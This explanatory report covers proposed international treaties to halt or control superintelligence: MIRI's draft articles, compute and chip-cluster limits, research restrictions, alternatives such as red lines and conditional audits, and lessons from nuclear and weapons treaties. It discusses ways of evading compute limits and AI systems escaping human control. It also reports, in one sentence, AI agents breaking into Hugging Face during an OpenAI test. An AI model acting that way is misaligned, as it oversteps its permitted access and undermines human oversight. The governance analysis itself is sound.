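# How an international treaty to control superintelligence could work across levels of government

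## What is being proposed, and which levels of government does it touch?

A treaty on artificial superintelligence would commit countries to halt, or at least control, the development of AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers and campaign groups have argued for such a treaty since 2023, and some have drafted texts, but no country has signed one. No treaty in force limits how capable an AI may be. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a country could join it and still let its companies build AI with no limit on capability.

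National governments would sign the treaty, but companies and other levels of government control much of what it would need to cover. Companies train the models. A county board may decide whether a data centre can be built, and a state or province may regulate the electricity it uses. In Europe, much of the law on AI models comes from the European Union.

### The basic terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no agreed legal definition. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses the word for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American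 nonprofit, is the fullest draft so far, with fifteen articles. The MIRI draft uses a narrower test, under which an AI counts as ASI if it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the draft's limits is presumed to be trying to build ASI, whatever their intent. In practice, developers would therefore mostly face a numerical limit.

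The number measures the size of a training run, the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters. These are the billions or trillions of numerical values that determine how the model behaves. Training includes later adjustment of a finished model, but not prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The size of a run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. AI chips are processors designed mainly for this kind of work. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. It can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the MIRI draft uses.

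The MIRI draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much computation each (10²⁵ FLOP), starting with GPT-4. A single H100 chip at its full rated speed would need about 320 years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers link thousands of chips. These chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, which is the main reason the drafters think outsiders could check a limit.

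### Why a national halt would not be enough

Proponents want a treaty because they expect that if one country halts development, another will take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, would likely gain a couple of years. Those figures are based on how far rivals trailed at the time. A follower that could no longer learn from the leader's releases might take longer, and the estimate does not cover how far the frontier then was from ASI. The argument for a treaty does not depend on the exact gap, because each government would be better off if nobody built a system that escaped human control, but each could also gain by continuing while the others wait. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) urged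 the United States, "or California, specifically", to act at once, since nearly all the leading companies are there, but it did not expect any country to give up its advantage for long unless the rest did the same.

### From an "IAEA for superintelligence" to draft treaties

The best-known early call came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then put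 it into practice. The agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving questions such as what an AI may say to each country's own government.

One of their ideas was to cap how fast capability could grow each year, and they did not ask for a halt. They argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising. This is a serious objection to everything that follows, although it came from people whose company was trying to build superintelligence.

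In November 2023, when few concrete drafts existed, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed draft articles for a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing. Another draft, *Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its drafters admitted that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

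The Statement on Superintelligence did more to spread the idea than any of these texts. The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it the same day. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The signatories were an unusual mix that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The institute's website has since shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

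Public agreement is harder to gauge. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, since some of the other 95% may have had no view or may have wanted lighter rules. The 64% figure is the better guide to public opinion, though it comes from an organisation that has taken a side in the debate.

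The Statement is a single sentence that mentions no treaty or inspectors and does not assign the prohibition to any government. The MIRI draft, which followed in November 2025, was meant to fill those gaps. It puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that other countries would join. The earlier text on the book's website relied on a strong central authority, but the November draft leaves most of the checking to the leading members and their intelligence agencies. MIRI's team does not expect governments to adopt the whole document. They think several agreements might cover different parts of it, as happened with nuclear weapons, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist. A conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), came out in July 2026. In June, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for a treaty to general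 readers in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

### How a treaty comes to bind

A draft from a nonprofit binds nobody. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the steps that would turn one into law. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so it makes no legal difference that MIRI calls its text an "agreement". A summit declaration, however, may not be binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to bind themselves.

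States first negotiate a text and then adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, two-thirds of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. States then sign the treaty. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. That obligation could matter a good deal here. A government that signed a halt on large training runs and then rushed one through would have trouble showing that it had complied.

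Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home, often from a legislature, and to pass whatever laws it will need. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not be in force. The treaty normally sets the condition for that, such as a fixed number of ratifications or ratification by a particular group of states. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first have consented to be bound. This can take years. The Vienna Convention was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, for treaties that include international organisations among their parties, was still not in force when the United Nations Treaty Collection issued its guide in 1999. States that don't want to wait can agree to provisional application, under which they apply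 all or part of a treaty before it enters into force.

Once a treaty is in force, the states that have consented to it are its parties and must perform it in good faith. It creates no duties for countries that stay out, and it does not usually bind companies directly. A firm that trained a forbidden model would not itself breach the treaty, because it is not a party, but its government would if it had promised to prevent such training and failed to do so. Governments therefore need to implement the treaty in domestic law, with offences, permits and inspectors' rights of entry. Two rules of the United Nations convention make this step awkward for federal countries. A treaty normally binds a party across its entire territory, and a party may not use its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform. A national government could thus be responsible under international law for something that,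 under its own constitution, only a province has the power to do.

### Levels of government

Political scientists use the term multilevel governance for the sharing of authority among international, regional, national, state or provincial, and local bodies. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) distinguishes two ways to arrange it. In Type I, authority sits in a few general-purpose tiers, such as town, state and nation. Each tier handles many subjects, smaller territories sit wholly inside larger ones, and the structure lasts for decades. Type II consists of single-task bodies whose territories overlap and which governments create or dissolve as needs change. Examples include American water and fire districts and most international regimes, such as those for whaling and the ozone layer.

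An agency for superintelligence would be a Type II, or task-specific, body, and research suggests that such bodies may not last. Of the 1,063 intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 survived a decade later. Hooghe and Marks cite an estimate that domestic government agencies cease to exist at about a fifth of the rate of international ones. This is a concern because MIRI's team wants a halt that could last for decades. Task-specific bodies also tend to depend on the general-purpose governments around them. Inspectors, for example, would need a national or state law that gives them access to data centres.

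Each added level of government also brings in more jurisdictions that have to coordinate when their decisions affect one another, and the effort rises steeply with the number involved. Two players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other for cheating. In a large group, defectors are harder to punish and free-riding is more tempting. This helps to explain why the MIRI draft starts with a council of two, even though it aims to be worldwide.

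Subsidiarity is the principle that a task should fall to the lowest level of government able to do it adequately. Its best-known legal form is Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. Outside its areas of exclusive competence, the Union may act only where its member states, at national, regional or local level, cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can do so better. The European Committee of the Regions' *What is subsidiarity* gives the purpose as keeping decisions as close as possible to the citizen. To help enforce the principle, national parliaments have eight weeks to scrutinise a proposal and may bring in regional parliaments that have legislative powers, as the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains.

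Subsidiarity can justify moving a task to a higher level of government, though people often invoke it to keep power local. No town or country can protect itself from a superintelligence built somewhere else, so subsidiarity supports a prohibition at the global level. A data centre's noise and water use are local matters, and superintelligence gives a world body no reason to rule on them.

Control over AI is currently spread thinly across all these levels. Companies have the most direct control, since they decide what to train and when to release it. A few companies control the supply of hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can supply. Local authorities grant or refuse land-use and building permits for data centres. States and provinces often regulate electricity, and some have passed their own AI laws. In 2025,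 California enacted one that required the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

National governments control exports, criminal law, the intelligence services and foreign policy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These companies must assess and reduce risks, but the Act does not limit the size of models, and member states remain responsible for national security. At the United Nations, the General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

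## What would the treaty forbid, and what would stay legal?

The MIRI draft would stop everyone from training more powerful general-purpose models but let people keep using existing ones. It would limit the size of training runs, the locations of large groups of AI chips, and research that could make those limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues call their numbers for these limits best guesses that need further study. Other proposals would restrict developers on different grounds, such as a failed safety audit or a dangerous ability in the model.

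### Limits on training runs

Article IV's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute.

The draft would allow models that already exist when the agreement enters into force up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. No government could get all the copies back, so the limit is meant only to prevent large modifications.

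Developers would need permission for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller runs. They would first give the coalition's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Under the MIRI draft, developers could not start until they had approval. The earlier text on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more lenient, counting 30 days of silence from its agency as approval unless the agency asked for more time.

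### Why the draft also counts chips

A limit on total computation is hard to enforce alone, because even a small amount of hardware can reach any total if it runs long enough, so the draft also limits how much hardware people may keep unmonitored. Within 120 days of entry into force, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

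Sixteen H100s running at full speed, 989 trillion operations a second each, perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long. Real training runs never keep the chips fully busy. If the chips do useful work at half their rated speed, these times double.

| Size of run | Rule in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at half utilisation |
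|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need permission above this | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models above this | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on new training above this | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days and two years, but they assume half utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the 989 figure. So a skilled cheat could realistically achieve the times in the faster column.

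The cluster limit supports the training limit by making secret violations slow. Someone with 16 hidden chips would need at least two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and would risk discovery the whole time. With 1,600 hidden chips, the same run would take a week. The protection is weaker for existing models, since 16 chips could reach the 10²³ limit in about ten weeks. It is weaker still at 10²² FLOP, which the drafters concede people could feasibly reach on undeclared chips. They might lower the cluster limit to eight chips, which would double the time that a cluster at the limit needs for each run. But smaller clusters are harder to find. A data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to locate, while one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

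One way to evade the rule is to spread the chips across many sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly. Under the draft, chips that share a workload over a network count as a single cluster wherever they are, and governments may not split clusters to escape the rule. The draft also caps a cluster's combined memory at that of 16 H100s, which makes it harder to train a large model across many small sites.

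### Research and approved techniques

Better algorithms would let developers train increasingly capable models with a legal amount of computation, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to stop. Governments could not fund or host prohibited research, or help anyone teach or publish it.

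The technical body would also keep a list of approved techniques, and any run above 10²² FLOP could use only those. Inspectors could simply check a developer's training code against the list, and an unlisted method would probably mean that somebody had been doing research the agreement restricts.

### What would stay legal

Companies could keep running the models they had when the agreement took effect, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, on monitored chips. They would still own the chips, although owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Chip factories could keep producing under supervision. The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided it does not advance AI's general abilities.

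The technical body could exempt some new training from the ordinary limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety testing and other uses that its director-general judged safe. For example, a hospital group that wanted to train a very large diagnostic model would need the director-general's agreement, and either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

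### The main alternatives

In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set its ban at the same 10²⁴ FLOP and began regulation at 10²¹, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's begins. It was much harsher in that it would have prohibited possessing and using models above the cap, as well as developing them. On a plain reading, that includes GPT-4. This part looks unworkable now that so many large models are free to download. The draft also banned human-level AI outright, however little computation it needed, but it did not ban research. Andrea Miotti, who wrote the draft, still called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

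*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which large training runs stay legal unless auditors find a serious problem. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries, would set a computation threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too. Unlike several other proposals, it makes no exception allowing a joint international laboratory to train models forbidden to everyone else.

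Another approach is to draw "red lines" around particular abilities or uses, such as an AI that can copy itself without permission or help someone build a biological weapon. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with the signatures of more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations, urged governments to agree on such lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They have not done so, with less than a month left. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking governments to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

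Governments' efforts so far have been looser. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. In November several AI companies signed the Paris Call, a French-led declaration, and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French group that helped organise the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacked strong enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

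A year after the Global Call, CeSIA and two partner organisations called more specifically for governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). On the same day, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called for a complete halt to recursive self-improvement in *Statement* (2026). He wanted every country to act immediately through its own laws, without waiting for a treaty. Under his proposal, companies would need a licence before they developed a system and another before they released it, their executives could face criminal charges if it did significant harm, and countries would shut out firms that failed basic safety requirements.

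### Is computing power too weak a measure?

Critics of FLOP limits point out that the link between computation and ability is an observed trend, not a law of nature, so a large model may be harmless and a small one with excellent data or a clever algorithm may be dangerous. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model later uses to work through a problem, and developers have made models more capable by increasing that. Drafters disagree about where the danger begins. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for international regulation ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

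Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, while a developer can estimate the computation in advance. Because computation is a crude measure, they set the limit low, restrict research on algorithms and let the technical body test newly trained models for unexpected abilities. The 2023 draft called its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provided for yearly reviews, and its outright ban on human-level AI would have applied to a dangerous system trained with less computation than the cap. These are fair answers to the complaint that a computation limit will catch some harmless models. They are less convincing about small, dangerous models, because a treaty that missed even one could fail completely.

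Models that already exist are a bigger problem for the MIRI draft now than when it appeared. The drafters judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. In the summer of 2026, as Aguirre recalled, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test that OpenAI ran. A ban on new training starting the next day would not have removed the models those agents ran on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must also control its use, and that those controls would be more invasive. This may be why limits on recursive self-improvement have gained support, since they apply to what a model does and not to how much computation went into it. But someone would have to decide how much of a company's research an AI may do before it counts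 as recursive self-improvement, and Aguirre's statement includes no test for this.

The conditional treaty uses computation only as a first filter, so training of a large, harmless model could continue once the model passed its audit. The treaty's safety institutes could also add other measures to catch smaller models. The audits are its weakness. Scholefield and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Results are also hard to interpret. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. The proposal is vague about what happens when the results are uncertain. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable,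 but governments have to enforce a pause only if the institutes determine that it is not. If an institute can't tell, a developer could argue that training may continue.

Red lines directly forbid what people fear, so they don't need a proxy. But they depend on the same immature tests, and a test can find a forbidden ability only once some model has it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, tried to deal with this by shifting the burden of proof to developers. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would make them show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through careful experiments or mathematical proofs. If regulators insisted on mathematical proofs, the red lines would amount to a halt, because no company could supply them for today's most advanced models.

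### The cost to science

The treaty's restrictions on research would extend to teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they defend this one because AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so a treaty that limited only computation would let progress continue through algorithms. Steady improvement might eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and governments would then have to monitor them, which the drafters consider morally undesirable. A sudden discovery could have the same effect with little warning.

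They expect the ban to be fairly broad within AI but to do negligible damage outside it. The second claim is harder to believe. The number of people directly affected is small by the standards of world science, since about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and some 70,000 people attend the main conferences. But Article VIII also covers advances in making AI chips, and factories use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips, so a strict reading could hold back ordinary electronics. It is also unclear which general-purpose methods the ban would cover, because a better way to train models that find new drugs might work just as well for other kinds of models. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body.

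American law has some precedent for secrecy on this scale. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. It is still unsettled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government took the magazine *The Progressive* to court over its plan to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

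The other proposals would restrict scientists less. The 2023 draft would have let them improve algorithms but lowered the computation limits to compensate, so each advance would have reduced how much computing everyone else could legally use. The conditional treaty regulates developers of large models, not published research. A halt to recursive self-improvement would mainly restrict research by machines, although it would also affect laboratories that already relied on AI for their experiments.

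### The benefits a halt would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised tools. They also considered destroying existing chips, which would greatly slow any country trying to break out of the agreement, but decided against it because too many of the chips' uses would be lost.

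The exemptions help only where the benefit comes from a specialised system. If the best hope for new treatments is a general-purpose model that can reason across all of biology and chemistry, an exemption for medical technology will do little for patients, because the drafters want to prevent that kind of model. Aguirre, however, believes that controllable tools can drive discovery and cure diseases without such a model.

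The drafters' main argument is that no government would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may not think that avoiding it justifies decades without more capable AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case it does not.

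Users would have lost the most under the 2023 draft, which would have taken away the large models they already had. Under the conditional treaty, they would lose little as long as models passed their audits, but the treaty would also do less about the other harms of rapid progress. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind it, has left mass unemployment and extreme inequality out of its scope, whereas Scher and colleagues argue that a long halt would give governments time to prepare for problems like these. The burdens of national licensing fall unevenly. A country that shut out an unsafe company would lose that company's products at once, and would still be exposed to its models as long as other countries let the company operate.

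## What do earlier treaties on dangerous technologies show?

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies by treaty for more than a century, with very uneven results. One treaty has almost ended production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Another banned biological weapons, but a government that helped write it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Drafters of AI treaties borrow from this record, but *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, warns that plans modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much world politics has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules and organisations instead of creating new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

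### The Baruch Plan

The first major proposal to control nuclear technology was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

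The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before they set up controls. It also refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans feared that a ban without inspections would disarm only them. At the end of 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

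The dispute was largely about who would give up an advantage first. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by having the United States and China stop large training runs at the same time and allow each other to inspect. But the country that was ahead when the halt began would keep better models and more chips, so the other could still object, as Moscow did, that the treaty froze its rival's lead.

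### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. More than 190 countries have joined.

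In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors also verified more than 24,000 seals, which reveal whether anyone has opened a container or a room. Even so, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 states covered by its conclusions for 2024, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

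In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke and nine have them today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the American think tank CSIS. No country has managed to build a nuclear weapon while it was under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and its inspections. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty existed. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them before joining in 1991. North Korea joined and cheated, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

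After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that experts later judged might have been less than a year from a test. Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked that countries used their declared sites as they said. It then began to look for undeclared sites too, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

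The NPT regime is now under strain. Its members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences keep failing over a single regional quarrel and should not focus on such issues. The treaty's obligations remain the same without an agreed document, but six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault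 lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses.

Inspectors also lost track of material they had been monitoring. As of early June 2026, they had been shut out of some key Iranian sites for a year, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. Later that month the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. The IAEA's director general said it required inspections, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to allow them (Kelly (2026), *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Before the 2025 attacks Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The IAEA counts 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon, so Iran's stock would be enough for roughly ten if enriched further. A government asked to declare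 its AI data centres might well worry that it was giving an enemy a list of targets.

Several features of the NPT would suit an AI treaty. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and necessary for the forbidden activity, so inspectors have something physical to count. The NPT also offers its members peaceful nuclear technology, and Scher and colleagues suggest similarly rewarding members of an AI treaty with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. CSIS describes one theory that the NPT worked during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to restrain their allies, which is close to what MIRI's team hopes the United States and China would do. The theory does not explain, though, why the treaty has lasted more than thirty years since the Cold War ended. Under the NPT, however, the superpowers kept their own weapons. A halt on superintelligence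 would bind the strongest countries too, which is fairer to everyone else but would require far more of the two governments whose support matters most.

### American and Soviet arms limits

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their own weapons in a series of treaties with each other. The first, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers each side had, and each checked the other by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. For 13 years, American inspectors were also stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors outside a plant in Utah.

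START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, though much of that decline was due to the end of the Cold War.

Most of this system has since collapsed. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile and left the INF Treaty in August 2019. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

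The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the best precedent for intrusive checks between rivals. American inspectors counted the missiles leaving a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and inspectors at a chip factory could count chips in much the same way. Nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI because governments owned all of them and there was no commercial market for them. The limits also left a wide margin for error. If Russia had hidden 50 extra warheads, the United States would still have had more than enough to deter an attack, whereas a single hidden project that reached superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

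### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) make similar promises, but only the chemical one has inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including newly invented ones. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, and the OPCW verified that they were all destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline.

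The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects ordinary businesses. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and before the pandemic its teams visited about 240 a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a company to protect trade secrets during a visit, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. Parties must also make the banned activities crimes under their own law, so the bans apply to private individuals as well as governments.

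Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have nevertheless used chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on towns in 2017 and 2018, so Syria had kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal. The other parties suspended its voting rights in 2021. Britain blames Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. The convention also lets a party request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site in another country at short notice. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the country that requested it.

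The BWC, in force since 1975, has nearly as many members but no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. At about the time it ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the country's biological weapons work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to check. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

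Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and the country's work on biological defence. AI companies would probably make much the same complaint.

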